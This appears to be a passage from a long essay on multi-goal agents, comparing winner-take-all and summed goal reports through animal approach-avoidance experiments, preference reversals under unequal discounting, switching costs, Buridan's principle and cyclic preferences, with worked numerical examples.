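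When moridinamael added up the goals' pulls instead of picking the strongest, the agent settled in one spot. Adding up the pulls at each step isn't the same as maximising expected utility, and whether it leaves the agent stuck depends on how the pulls weaken with distance. Take two targets ten steps apart on a line. If each has a pull of 10 that falls by 1 per step, the sum is 10 everywhere between them, so the agent has no reason to move. If each pull shrinks by a fifth per step instead, the sum is 6.55 at the midpoint and 6.72 one step to either side, so the agent leaves the middle and goes to one of the targets.

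The evidence in all these cases is pictures, most of which show one agent's path. They show that a very simple winner-take-all agent *can* circulate, give up on a target or become distracted. For the summed version, a picture is nearly enough, since it shows that the agent has stopped moving and so isn't reaching anything new. But calling an agent distracted implies that it reaches its targets less often, and testing that requires counting visits over many runs, with and without the object. The pictures also don't show how wide a range of settings produces each behaviour. The paths resemble human habits, and Moridinamael named the abandoned target an "ugh field" and the portable object a "smartphone", but many other mechanisms could produce the same paths. The post presents the work as playful and speculative, and doesn't claim to have proved anything about people.

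### Rats between food and shock

In 1934 Clark Hull observed that rats run faster as they get closer to food, which became known as the goal gradient. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* describes a similar effect in people. Customers bought coffee more often when they had a 12-stamp loyalty card with two stamps already on it than when they had an empty 10-stamp card, though both groups needed ten more stamps. But speed is an imperfect measure of how strongly an animal wants something. In *Running-Speed Goal Gradient With Massed Training*, Gerjuoy and Schroeder (1964) timed 16 rats on a 4-foot runway. The rats ran fastest in the middle, perhaps because they had to slow down before the end.

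Neal Miller studied what happens when an animal both wants and fears the same place. He trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the food. On later trials they went part of the way and stopped. The stronger the shock had been, the further from the food they stopped, according to the encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*. Miller proposed that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow as the animal gets nearer, but avoidance grows faster.

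The stopping point follows from two straight lines. At a distance *d* from the food, let the approach goal report *a* − *md* and the avoidance goal report *v* − *nd*. The numbers *a* and *v* are the reports at the food itself, and *m* and *n* are the amounts by which they fall per step. The reports are equal when

*d* = (*v* − *a*) ÷ (*n* − *m*)

Suppose approach is 10 − 0.5*d* and avoidance is 16 − 2*d*. The lines cross at 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 steps. Approach is stronger beyond that point and avoidance is stronger within it, so the animal hesitates four steps from the food. A stronger shock that raises *v* from 16 to 19 moves this point out to six steps. With the original shock, extra hunger that raises *a* from 10 to 13 moves it in to two steps, and at *a* = 16 the animal reaches the food.

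The animal settles where the two lines cross only if avoidance is the steeper line. If approach were steeper, the animal would flee when it was farther away than the crossing and rush in when it was closer.

Miller and his colleague Judson Brown tested the model partly by measuring how hard rats pulled towards food or away from the site of a shock. *Hunger Cues Versus the Passage of Time* (Redd, 1966) reviews these experiments. Brown found that rats pulled less hard towards food when they were less hungry, and harder away from the site of a shock when the shock had been stronger. Stronger shocks also made the avoidance gradient less steep. In the formula, each of these changes moves the stopping point away from the food.

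Miller and Doris Kraeling tested the difference in steepness by varying how similar an alley was to the one where the rats had been shocked. In an identical alley 23% of the rats reached the food, compared with 37% in a moderately different one and 70% in the most different one. Fear therefore faded faster than the attraction of food as the alleys became less similar. The rats had learned to approach before they learned to avoid, however, which was a weakness of the test. Edward Murray and Miller then trained separate groups to approach or to avoid, measured their pulls, and again found that avoidance faded faster. Brown and Miller explained the difference by proposing that a rat is equally hungry in any alley but has learned to fear a particular one.

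The model predicts where an animal will hesitate, but the animal's behaviour there depends on how it combines the two tendencies. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* describes the classical method as subtracting one gradient from the other. In the example, the net pull towards the food shrinks from 6 at eight steps to 0 at four, so an animal that subtracts slows down and stops there. A winner-take-all animal approaches at full strength until it crosses the four-step point, then retreats back across it and turns around again, so it dithers in space. Random variation would also make a subtracting animal waver, so wavering alone doesn't distinguish the two.

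The strength of the pull might distinguish winner-take-all choice from subtraction. In a 1963 experiment that Redd describes, rats pulled harder and harder towards the food until they reached the crossing point, and their pull weakened when the experimenters forced them beyond it. The increase fits winner-take-all choice better, because under subtraction the pull should already have been shrinking. But strict winner-take-all choice implies an immediate reversal at the crossing, not a gradual weakening, so the result doesn't fit either rule fully.

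More recent experiments with mice show the wavering directly. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, put hungry mice in a chamber with liquid food on an electrified metal grid and a safe area next to it. The mice went quickly to the food when the current was off. A current of 0.12 milliamps limited their eating, and they repeatedly advanced and retreated at the edge of the grid. At 0.7 milliamps they ate about as little, but they wavered much less and rested more in the safe area. Miller's model can account for this if the stronger shock moved the stopping point back from the edge.

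*Evaluation of behavioural selection processes in conflict scenarios* describes an animal counterpart of moridinamael's abandoned target. The experimenters raised the shock in steps until each of ten mice gave up on a reward. The shock reached 0.4 milliamps for two mice, 0.8 for six and 1.0 for the other two. Shocks too weak to make a mouse give up still affected its behaviour, since the mice froze more as the current increased, whereas in the simple winner-take-all model an aversion that loses has no effect.

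### How waiting reverses a choice

Such gradients can extend over time as well as space. Redd mentions a 1964 experiment in which the main cue was time from the goal, and the point at which the animals wavered depended on that time in the same way. Delay adds a complication because an agent can often choose between two rewards well before either is available, and then choose again later.

Suppose goal S assigns its reward a value of 10, and its report halves for each day of waiting. Goal L assigns a value of 8 to a different reward, which arrives two days after S's, and its report falls by a tenth for each day of waiting. The agent can have only one of the two rewards.

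| Days until the sooner reward | Report of goal S | Report of goal L | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 5.25 | L |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.83 | L |
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.48 | S |

A day ahead, the agent plans to wait for the later reward, but on the day it takes the sooner one. Its preference switches about 18 hours before the sooner reward is due, only because time has passed. If the same choice recurs every week, goal L wins whenever the agent makes plans, but the agent never gets L's reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses preferences like these, which can lead to a series of decisions that serve an agent's lasting concerns very badly.

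The reversal happens because the goals discount differently, not because the choice is winner-take-all. Each reward matters to only one goal, so adding the reports gives the same numbers as the table. A day ahead, the sooner reward totals 5 + 0 and the later one 0 + 5.83, and on the day the totals are 10 and 6.48. The adding rule therefore reverses its choice at the same moment as winner-take-all. If both reports fell by a tenth per day of delay, S would lead by 9 to 5.83 a day ahead and by 10 to 6.48 on the day. The ratio between them would never change, so neither rule would reverse its choice.

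The economists Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, trace the description of such reversals to Robert Strotz in 1955 and connect it with the impulsiveness that George Ainslie described in 1975. They also cite Ainslie's work as evidence that animals make inconsistent choices over time. They study how a group should choose when its members are each consistent over time but differ in patience, and they suggest that the members could also be different motives within one person.

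In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 per day and Patience has 0.8. Together they must choose between 10 units of utility each today and 15 each tomorrow. Today's option totals 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's totals 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 now. If both options are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait.

This happens because the impatient person's share of the total shrinks faster. Between today and tomorrow, the pair's joint discount factor is the average of the two, 0.65. Between tomorrow and the day after, it is (0.25 + 0.64) ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.68, and for later days it approaches Patience's 0.8. Waiting a day for 15 instead of taking 10 is worthwhile only if the factor is above 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67, so delaying both options by one day changes the choice. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum has this bias towards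 the present if the members value rewards equally and at least two with different discount factors have positive weight. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum values a reward *t* days away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value. This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula that psychologists and economists often use to describe impulsive choices.

Under winner-take-all choice, the result here depends on the type of report. With loss reports, Constantine stands to lose 2.5 by waiting and Patience stands to lose 2 by not waiting, so Constantine wins. A day earlier the losses are 1.25 and 1.6, so Patience wins, and the choice reverses as it does under the adding rule. With level reports, Patience wins by 12 to 10 on the day and by 9.6 to 5 the day before, so there is no reversal. But when goals value the same rewards equally and differ only in patience, the most patient one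 always has the highest level report, so the others never have any influence.

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem shows that this price is hard to avoid. It concerns smooth formulas that turn the members' utilities into a single measure for the group. If all the members have different discount factors, such a formula can't meet three conditions at once:

- it prefers one plan to another whenever every member does;
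- it ranks plans the same way however far off they are, and ignores any periods in which they are identical;
- it reflects the preferences of more than one member.

A compromise discount factor can lead an agent to choose a plan that every goal ranks below an available alternative. Suppose one goal gives weight only to today, with a discount factor of 0, and another weights all days equally, with a factor of 1. Compared with a steady plan, an alternative gives 1 unit more today, 6 less tomorrow and 6 more the day after. Both goals gain 1 unit from the alternative, but an agent that applies the average factor of 0.5 calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and keeps the steady plan, which is dominated.

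The theorem doesn't apply directly to the winner-take-all rule, because taking a maximum isn't a smooth operation and the rule may not correspond to any single measure. But the examples show that the rule can have the same problem.

The second condition is also open to question. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates two properties. *Time consistency* means that a plan that is best today is still best when the agent reconsiders it later. *Time invariance* means that preferences don't change when the dates of the choice and the rewards all shift by the same amount. A group can remain time-consistent by giving up time invariance. In the example of S and L, the agent would keep to its plan if it went on using the values it calculated a day ahead, 5 for the sooner reward and 5.83 for the later one, instead of asking for new reports on the day.

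So the reversal requires both unequal discounting and a new comparison from the present moment, which an agent makes automatically if it consults its goals at every step. Keeping the original values has its own drawback, because goal S's influence relative to goal L's falls by a factor of 1.8 each day, to less than 1/350 of its starting level after ten days.

In an experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. The experiment used tokens with different cash values in place of real delays, so the participants' own impatience can't explain the result.

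### Steering with lures

If near things get higher reports, anyone who controls what is near the agent can influence where it goes. Suppose, as before, that pulls shrink by a fifth per step. The agent is eight steps from a target that has a pull of 10 on contact. Somebody places a lure with a pull of 3 on contact one step away from the agent, in the opposite direction. If the agent steps towards the lure, the lure's pull is 3 and the target's is 1.34. If it steps towards the target instead, the lure's pull is 1.92 and the target's is 2.10.

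The lure wins by 3 to 2.10 with level reports and by 1.08 to 0.76 with loss reports. It also wins under the adding rule, by 4.34 to 4.02. If the lure moves ahead by one step each time, the agent follows it indefinitely and gets further from the target.

The rules lead to different choices when more goals count against following the lure. Suppose a second target, with its own goal, has the same pull and location as the first. The adding rule now scores a step towards the targets at 6.11 and a step towards the lure at 5.68, so the agent ignores the lure. A winner-take-all agent is easier to steer because the lure only has to beat the strongest goal. It still follows the lure here, and would do so with any number of extra goals of the same strength.

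Following a lure is sometimes the right choice. If the agent received 3 at every step, the discounted total would be 12, which is more than the target is worth. The agent loses out only when the lure yields less reward than expected. A goal that learned from its rewards would gradually lower the value it assigned to a carrot it never reached, but moridinamael's agent can't learn, so it would follow the carrot forever.

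Someone can similarly keep the agent from a target by putting something it is averse to beside the route. The aversion only has to outweigh the target's pull at that point. Conversely, Moridinamael suggests placing attractive intermediate targets that lead the agent around an aversion and on to something it wants.

An outsider can gain similar control by choosing when the agent decides. Someone who would profit if the agent took goal S's reward can wait until the day and offer a free choice, while someone who would profit if it took goal L's can ask for a binding decision the day before. Neither has to change the rewards or deceive the agent.

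The agent could also bind itself by locking away the sooner reward while goal L is still ahead. Whether it does depends on which goal L's values predict will control later choices. If they assume that L will control them all, as in separate Q-learning, the lock adds no value for L, and its loss report is 0. Goal S would lose 5 from the lock, so S wins and the agent leaves the reward within reach. If L's values have been learned with S taking over the next day, L's expected loss without the lock is 5.83, which exceeds S's 5, so L wins and the agent uses the lock.

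## Thresholds, switching and persistence

An agent that follows its strongest report can switch goals because of a tiny change in one number. The harm depends mainly on the resources needed to switch.

### Two needs and a five-minute walk

Suppose an animal's hunger and thirst are both 20. A minute of eating lowers hunger by 1, a minute of drinking lowers thirst by 1, and the water is five minutes' walk from the food. The animal starts at the food. Every minute it compares the two needs and serves the greater one, staying where it is if they are equal.

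After one minute its hunger is 19, so it walks to the water. It drinks for two minutes, which brings thirst down to 18, then walks back and eats for two minutes. From then on it walks for five minutes for every two minutes of eating or drinking. Satisfying both needs takes 140 minutes, including 100 minutes of walking. An animal that ate its fill and then drank its fill would need 45 minutes.

Comparing its needs more often makes the animal slower. If it compares them every half-minute, each visit lasts only one minute and the total time rises to 240 minutes. If the needs also change during the walk, the animal may turn back before it arrives. Suppose it leaves the food with hunger at 19 and thirst at 20, and hunger grows 0.3 a minute faster than thirst. After four minutes hunger exceeds thirst again, so the animal turns back. In this example, a strict winner-take-all rule produces the dithering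 that Humphrys expected from methods that add across goals.

### When switching is free

An animal with two competing needs could always perform the activity for which its motivation is highest. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) calls this strategy provably optimal if the animal can serve both needs at once, or alternate rapidly between them, at no cost. It cites *Optimal foraging for multiple nutrients in an unpredictable environment* (Houston, Higginson and McNamara, 2011) for the proof.

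"Motivation" here means the size of the deficit. In the version that Marshall and colleagues use, each resource reduces one deficit, both deficits fall at the same rate, and both matter equally. Something interrupts the animal at an unpredictable moment, and the animal's penalty is the sum of its squared deficits at that moment, *x*₁² + *x*₂². Squaring makes one large deficit worse than two moderate ones with the same total. Deficits of 20 and 0 give a penalty of 400, while 10 and 10 give 200.

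After a given time spent eating and drinking, the total deficit is the same however the animal has divided that time, so the sum of squares is lowest when the two deficits are as equal as possible. The rule of serving the greater deficit makes them equal as fast as possible and then keeps them level, so it gives the lowest penalty whenever the interruption comes.

A winner-take-all agent in which each goal's signal is its deficit therefore makes the same choices here as an agent that maximises expected utility, with the penalty as negative utility. Adding across goals can't improve these choices, because each action helps only one goal. If food also contains water, eating reduces both deficits and this simple version of the rule no longer applies. Marshall and colleagues suggest that this double benefit of eating may help explain why deprived animals often eat before they drink.

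### Making the animal stay

When switching takes time, the simplest way to avoid switching too often is to give the current activity a fixed bonus. Suppose the animal switches only when the other need is more than 5 points greater. It now eats for 6 minutes, drinks for 12, eats for 12, drinks for 8 and eats for 2. Including the four walks between food and water, this takes 60 minutes instead of 140.

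The bonus has to end when the need does. Otherwise the animal would stay at the water with no thirst left, because its hunger of 2 is less than the bonus of 5. A bonus also makes a meal harder to interrupt, even when the animal ought to stop eating. With hunger at 15, fear must exceed 20 before the animal runs. A designer can exempt fear from the rule, or cancel the bonus after any interruption so that the needs compete again without it.

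*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of bonus in a small robot that collects cylinders as if they were food. Each behaviour has a "busy signal" that strengthens it while it is in control. Even with this bonus, high levels of simulated dopamine could make the robot switch more often and mix parts of losing actions into its movements, while very low levels left it unable to start moving.

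*Positive feedback* replaces the fixed bonus with one that grows as the animal eats. In the model that Houston and Sumida published in 1985, the motivation to eat is the food deficit plus a feedback term *f*. Marshall and colleagues' account of the model amounts to this equation:

rate of change of *f* = β × (rate at which the deficit is falling) − α*f*

The number β sets the strength of the feedback and α sets how fast it fades. In this example, β = 2 and α = 0.2 per minute, and both needs start at 20 as before. Five minutes into the meal, the deficit has fallen to 15 but the feedback has reached 6.3, so the motivation to eat is 21.3. Thirst overtakes it after about eight minutes. The feedback for eating fades during the walk to the water, which makes the animal less likely to turn back.

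The feedback must fade fast enough. With α at 0 in this example, each minute of eating would raise the motivation to eat by 1. After 20 minutes the animal would have no food deficit but a motivation to eat of 40. Even with sensible settings, a threat that arrives five minutes into the meal must produce a motivation above 21.3 to interrupt it, although the food deficit is only 15.

Another remedy is for motivations to suppress one another. In Ludlow's 1976 model, the current activity inhibits all the others until one grows strong enough to overcome the inhibition. That activity then takes over and inhibits the rest. This prevents small differences from causing a switch, but it also suppresses responses to weak signs of danger. Ludlow's model and Houston and Sumida's produce such similar behaviour that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which one an animal uses.

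A *minimum commitment time* is easier to state. If the animal must stay at least ten minutes each time it arrives, it satisfies both needs in 55 minutes, with three walks. The rule also guarantees at most five minutes of walking for every ten at a resource. But if a predator appears or the food runs out in the second minute of a meal, the animal must still stay another eight. The rule needs exceptions for both cases, and each exception adds a threshold at which behaviour can switch.

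### When mutual inhibition helps

Marshall and colleagues asked whether mutual inhibition, which they call cross-inhibition, makes an animal more efficient. They added it to Houston and Sumida's model. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the deficits and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the motivations, then

rate of change of *v*₁ = *c*₁ × (rate of change of *x*₁) + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₃*v*₁ + *c*₄*v*₂

and the equation for *v*₂ is the mirror image. A negative *c*₃ makes a motivation decay, and a negative *c*₄ makes its rival suppress it. Setting *c*₄ to 0 and *c*₂ to −*c*₃ gives the original model with no inhibition. The simulated animal always goes to the resource with the greater motivation and can't feed or drink while travelling.

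The researchers scored each setting by its average penalty at the moment of interruption. They varied the travel time and the chance of interruption, each over a tenfold range. In every combination, the best setting had mutual inhibition stronger than the decay. The animal switched often and regularly without inhibition, but adding it made switches rarer and visits irregular.

When the deficits are equal and steady, one motivation's lead over the other changes at a rate of (*c*₃ − *c*₄) times the lead, so the balance between *c*₃ and *c*₄ determines whether the lead grows or shrinks. If *c*₃ = −2 and *c*₄ = −3, the factor is 1 and a small lead grows. If *c*₄ is −1 instead, the factor is −1, so the lead shrinks, the motivations stay close together and the animal switches more.

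The benefit was consistent but modest. All the settings with inhibition stronger than decay came within 3% of the best, and the gap between the best and worst settings averaged a little over 12%. Marshall and colleagues searched only within this family of mechanisms and didn't work out the best possible behaviour. *Inhibition and excitation shape activity selection* (Bose, Reina and Marshall, 2019) presents a later model in which performance may improve when the motivations oscillate, so some regular switching may be useful.

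The simulations contained no predator that the animal could escape, so they didn't measure the harm done by a slow response. The same equations, with fear in place of thirst, give an idea of it. If *c*₁ = 0, *c*₂ = 2, *c*₃ = −2, *c*₄ = −3 and hunger stays at 20, the motivation to flee can't start to grow unless fear exceeds 30. A fear of 40 takes control after 0.7 units of the model's time and a fear of 32 after 1.8, whereas an animal that simply compared fear with hunger would flee at once in both cases.

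### Persistence in mice

Real animals can persist with one goal even when switching takes almost no time or effort. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) held mice that were both hungry and thirsty in front of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. A smell signalled that a reward was available, and the first lick determined which one the mouse got. If the mice had always served the greater need, they would have evened out the two needs and then alternated between food and water.

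Mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose the same reward, food or water, many times in a row and then switched suddenly. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. The previous choice predicted the next one better than the levels of hunger and thirst did, although greater thirst made them more likely to choose water. Mice that could move freely behaved similarly. The result counts against the idea that the greater need alone determines each choice, but it fits a contest in which the current activity has a large advantage and chance plays a part.

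Richman and colleagues model this as a state that drifts randomly over a landscape whose shape depends on the animal's needs. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) had applied a similar idea to a simulated robot. Each motivation is a valley, and the robot acts on the one its state is in. It switches if noise carries the state over the ridge into another valley, or if a rival need grows so strong that the current valley disappears.

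An agent with this design keeps pursuing its current goal when the rival is weak, but switches when the rival is strong. When both needs are strong and equal, the two valleys can merge into one halfway between them, and the agent dithers. In a simulation where the food lay in a cold area, the agent approached and retreated several times before it was hungry enough to reach the food, much as Miller's rats did.

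### A maximiser that counts the walk

An agent that maximises expected utility needs no separate bonus, because it already takes travel time into account. Suppose the same animal, with the same penalty, has a hunger of 15 and a thirst of 20, and knows it has ten minutes left. If it is at the food, it can eat for ten minutes and end with a penalty of 5² + 20² = 425, or walk to the water, drink for the remaining five minutes and end with 15² + 15² = 450. It stays and eats, although its thirst is greater. If it were at the water with the same needs, it would stay and drink.

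A winner-take-all agent can do the same if it compares how much each goal would lose if the other won. Leaving the food would raise hunger's part of the penalty from 25 to 225, a loss of 200. Staying would leave thirst's part at 400 instead of 225, a loss of 175. Hunger therefore wins, and the animal stays without any bonus. The dithering animal compared only the sizes of its needs, which took no account of the walk.

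A maximiser's behaviour can also change abruptly. Suppose the animal is at the food with 20 minutes left and a thirst of 20. With a hunger of 23, its best plan is to eat for nine minutes, walk, and drink for six, but with a hunger of 24 it is to eat for the whole 20 minutes. The change comes at a hunger of about 23.8, where planned drinking drops from 5.6 minutes to none. Abrupt changes and persistence are therefore not evidence that an agent's preferences are incoherent.

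Animals seem to take into account how long switching takes. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments in several species where moving two food sources further apart led to longer visits and fewer switches. They also describe laboratory tasks where a reward becomes more likely the longer the animal has been away from it. In these tasks, the best policy is to switch less often when switching takes longer, and animals show the same trend.

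### Jumps in action and jumps in value

At the point where the maximiser switches plans, both plans have a penalty of about 414, so the value changes continuously even though the action jumps. This doesn't violate the continuity condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns value.

A strict priority among goals violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose an animal ranks safety so far above food that no meal can make up for any extra chance of being eaten. It would starve in its den if going out were always slightly more dangerous. The animal prefers being fed and safe to being hungry and safe, and prefers both to being eaten. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But for this animal, any gamble with even a one in a billion chance of being eaten is worse than being hungry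 and safe. With no such chance, the animal is certain to be fed and safe, which is better than the middle outcome, so no gamble is exactly as good.

A rule to ignore any risk below 1% and flee from any risk above it also breaks continuity, because the gamble goes from better than staying hungry and safe to worse without ever being equally good. A maximiser can have the same threshold without breaking continuity. If being hungry and safe has a utility of 0, being fed and safe 10, and being eaten −990, the maximiser accepts risks below 1%, refuses risks above it and is indifferent at exactly 1%. An observer can distinguish the two rules by offering a larger meal. If the meal's utility rises to 20, the maximiser's threshold moves to about 2%, while the fixed rule's stays at 1%.

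A utility function can include sharp thresholds. An animal might lose 1,000 units of utility as soon as its water reserves fall below some critical level. A drop of water could then make an enormous difference, but the animal would still accept a small enough chance of falling below that level in return for something good, which is all that continuity requires.

Winner-take-all choice need not involve strict priority. If fear's report rises smoothly with the chance of an attack, hunger will win when that chance is small enough. Strict priority, which violates expected utility theory, arises when a designer makes fear's report unbeatable at any sign of danger. This is one way to avoid the slow responses that persistence causes.

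### Buridan's principle

Marshall and colleagues started their simulated animal with slightly unequal deficits, because equal ones would have left it deadlocked. In *Buridan’s Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that this problem is not limited to exact ties. His principle is that no mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values.

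A donkey starts somewhere on the line between two bales of hay. If it starts at either bale, it stays there. Lamport assumes that the donkey's position after any given time depends continuously on where it started. As the starting point moves from the left bale to the right, the donkey's position an hour later must therefore pass through every point between them. So for some range of starting points, the donkey hasn't reached either bale after an hour. The same is true after a week, though the range may be extremely narrow.

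In the mutual-inhibition example, switching takes longer the less fear exceeds the threshold of 30. A fear of 32 takes control after 1.8 units of time, a fear of 30.1 after 4.6 and a fear of 30.01 after 6.9. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between fear and the threshold adds about 2.3 units, and at exactly 30 the switch never happens.

Lamport argues that neither a rule for undecided cases nor random noise eliminates indecision. A driver could follow a rule of stopping at a railway crossing if it isn't clear whether there is time to cross, but deciding whether the case is unclear is another discrete decision. Noise makes it practically impossible to trap the donkey on purpose, but it can push the donkey into indecision as easily as out of it.

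In a well-designed computer circuit, the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short extra wait makes the chance of failure negligible. Lamport accepts that no experiment could prove that a decision takes unlimited time. The practical risk is that a decision will occasionally take much longer than usual. He considers it an open question whether such a delay has ever caused an accident at a railway crossing.

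Both designs can face near-ties, because the reports compared by a winner-take-all agent and the expected utilities compared by a maximiser can be arbitrarily close. A bonus for the current activity only changes the point at which a tie occurs. A maximiser can account for what it loses by delaying, but it still has to decide when to stop deliberating.

A maximiser that can't decide between two options can sometimes compromise. In Lamport's example, someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla can have half of each. This works only if everything between the two options is acceptable. A pilot approaching a balloon can pass it in any direction, but Lamport shows that if the plane can't stop, some starting positions still lead to a collision.

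A winner-take-all agent can be tied between two actions even when their total values differ widely. In Humphrys's example with four goals, the strongest loss reports for and against one action were equal, although its total value was almost three times that of the alternative. An agent that adds values across goals is tied only when the totals are equal. By its own measure it then loses nothing by choosing either action, so it could choose at random and lose only the time it had already spent hesitating.

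## When the strongest report produces inconsistent preferences

Which of the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a winner-take-all agent breaks depends on what its goals report. With level reports it breaks only independence, but with loss reports it can also break transitivity. Its preferences can then form a cycle even though the agent and the options stay the same between choices.

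### Level reports and the coin toss

Suppose the outcome of every option is certain. With level reports, an option's score is in effect the highest value any goal gives it. The agent's choices can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C.

Scoring each option by its strongest report can produce inconsistent preferences when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose option *a* is worth 1 to goal 1 and 0 to goal 2, while option *b* is worth 0 to goal 1 and 1 to goal 2. Each option scores 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. A coin toss that gives *a* on heads and *b* on tails has an expected value of 0.5 for each goal, so it scores 0.5 and the agent prefers either option to the toss. This violates independence, which implies that an agent with no preference between two options shouldn't mind tossing a coin for them.

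The agent would even accept a loss to avoid the toss. If taking *a* meant giving up 0.4 of each goal's value, the goals would get 0.6 and −0.4, and the option would score 0.6, which still beats the toss. But both possible results of the toss score 1, so the agent would be accepting a loss to avoid a gamble that was certain to give it something it ranks higher.

This is harder to defend than the choices in Allais's urn example, where people avoid a risk of getting nothing. Risk-weighted expected utility, a rival to expected utility theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, permits such caution by giving extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. But the agent ranks the two results of this toss equally, so that theory also values the toss at 1.

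The encyclopedia also mentions the worry that agents who break independence will turn down free information. A level-report agent can do this in the earlier example with states X and Y. Action a is worth 1 to goal 1 in state X, 1 to goal 2 in state Y, and nothing otherwise, while the compromise action c is worth 0.8 to both goals in either state. If the agent doesn't know the state, a is worth 0.5 on average to each goal, so it takes c. If it learns the state first, it always takes a, because a is then worth 1 to one of the goals. An agent that foresaw this would score learning the state at 0.5 and staying ignorant at 0.8, so it would prefer not to know.

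An agent can avoid breaking independence by reversing the order of the calculation. It scores each possible result by the highest value it has under any goal, then averages the scores by probability. The toss now scores 1. This agent maximises expected utility, with the score as its utility function, so it meets all four conditions. It still takes a in both states, because a always scores 1 and c scores 0.8. Consistent preferences therefore don't prevent the agent from passing over c, which is better for both goals on average.

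### A cycle among three places

When there are only two options, a goal's loss report is the gap between the values it gives them, and the goal with the largest gap gets its way. Suppose an animal can spend the afternoon in one of three places, which its goals value as follows:

| Goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the choice is between A and B, the food goal would lose 2 at B, while the water and safety goals would each lose 1 at A, so food wins and the animal goes to A. Between B and C, water wins by 2 to 1 and the animal goes to B. Between C and A, safety wins by 2 to 1 and the animal goes to C. The animal therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher utility than itself.

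The adding rule is indifferent here, since each place has a total of 3. Majority voting among the goals cycles in the opposite direction, because B beats A on two goals, C beats B on two and A beats C on two. Green-Armytage explains that in voting theory, a majority rule cycle is a circle of pairwise defeats that leaves no candidate unbeaten. A majority vote depends only on how many goals are on each side, whereas the gap rule depends only on the largest stake.

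The cycle can occur even when the totals are unequal. If A improves by 0.4 for every goal, its total rises to 4.2. In a choice between A and C, safety would then lose 1.6 if the animal chose A, and the other two goals would lose 1.4 each if it chose C. The animal still prefers C to A, although A's total is 40% higher. It still prefers A to B and B to C.

### Why a cycle takes three goals

With two goals, the largest gap always favours the option with the higher total. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the goals' values for two options, *x* and *y*. If both goals prefer *x*, it has the higher total and also wins under the gap rule. If goal 1 prefers *x* and goal 2 prefers *y*, then *x* wins under the gap rule when

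*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*y*) > *u*₂(*y*) − *u*₂(*x*)

Rearranging the terms gives

*u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) > *u*₁(*y*) + *u*₂(*y*)

which is the condition for *x* to have the higher total. Totals can't form a cycle, so the gap rule can't either. The proof also works for expected values. An agent with two goals that chooses between two options at a time therefore meets all four conditions if its goals report their losses. With a third goal, two smaller gaps on the same side can outweigh the largest gap in the total, but the gap rule ignores them.

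In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) proved a more general result about a model in which a person compares two options on one dimension at a time, such as price or quality. A function converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and the person adds these up. With two dimensions, the choices are always transitive only if both dimensions have the same function, apart from a change of units. With three or more, they are always transitive only if every function is a straight line, which makes the method equivalent to adding up each option's values and comparing the totals.

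The three places illustrate the theorem. Suppose the animal raises each gap to some power before adding the gaps on each side. Every choice between two places sets one gap of 2 against two gaps of 1. If the animal adds the gaps unchanged, the two sides tie at 2. If it squares them, the single large gap wins by 4 to 2, and the preferences cycle as before. If it takes square roots, the two small gaps win by 2 to 1.41, and the preferences cycle the other way. Very high powers approximate the gap rule, and powers close to zero approximate majority voting.

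A designer therefore can't remove the cycles just by giving the losing goals some influence. As long as large gaps get more than proportional weight, some set of possible options will produce a cycle, though the agent may never face those options.

### All the options at once

The pairwise cycle doesn't determine what the animal does when all three places are available. With the original values, the result of Humphrys's negotiation depends on which goal leads first:

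- If food leads, safety takes over because it would lose 2 at A. Water would then lose 2 at C, which only equals safety's report, so the animal goes to C.
- If water leads, food takes over with a loss of 2, and the animal goes to A.
- If safety leads, water takes over with a loss of 2, and the animal goes to B.

The first leader is random, so the animal's destination is too.

If A is better by 0.4 for every goal, the negotiation ends at A whichever goal leads first. But if B becomes unavailable, the animal goes to C instead of A, even though it wouldn't have gone to B. As in the earlier example of irrelevant alternatives, its preference between A and C depends on which other options are available.

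Humphrys's untested alternative, which takes the action whose largest loss to any goal is smallest, has the same problem. Suppose option *a* is worth 5 to goal 1 and 2 to goal 2, and option *b* is worth 3 to each. Measured against each goal's best available option, the largest loss is 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*, so the rule picks *a*. If a third option, *c*, is worth 0 to goal 1 and 6 to goal 2, the largest losses become 4 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 5 for *c*, so the rule switches to *b*, even though the values of *a* and *b* have not changed.

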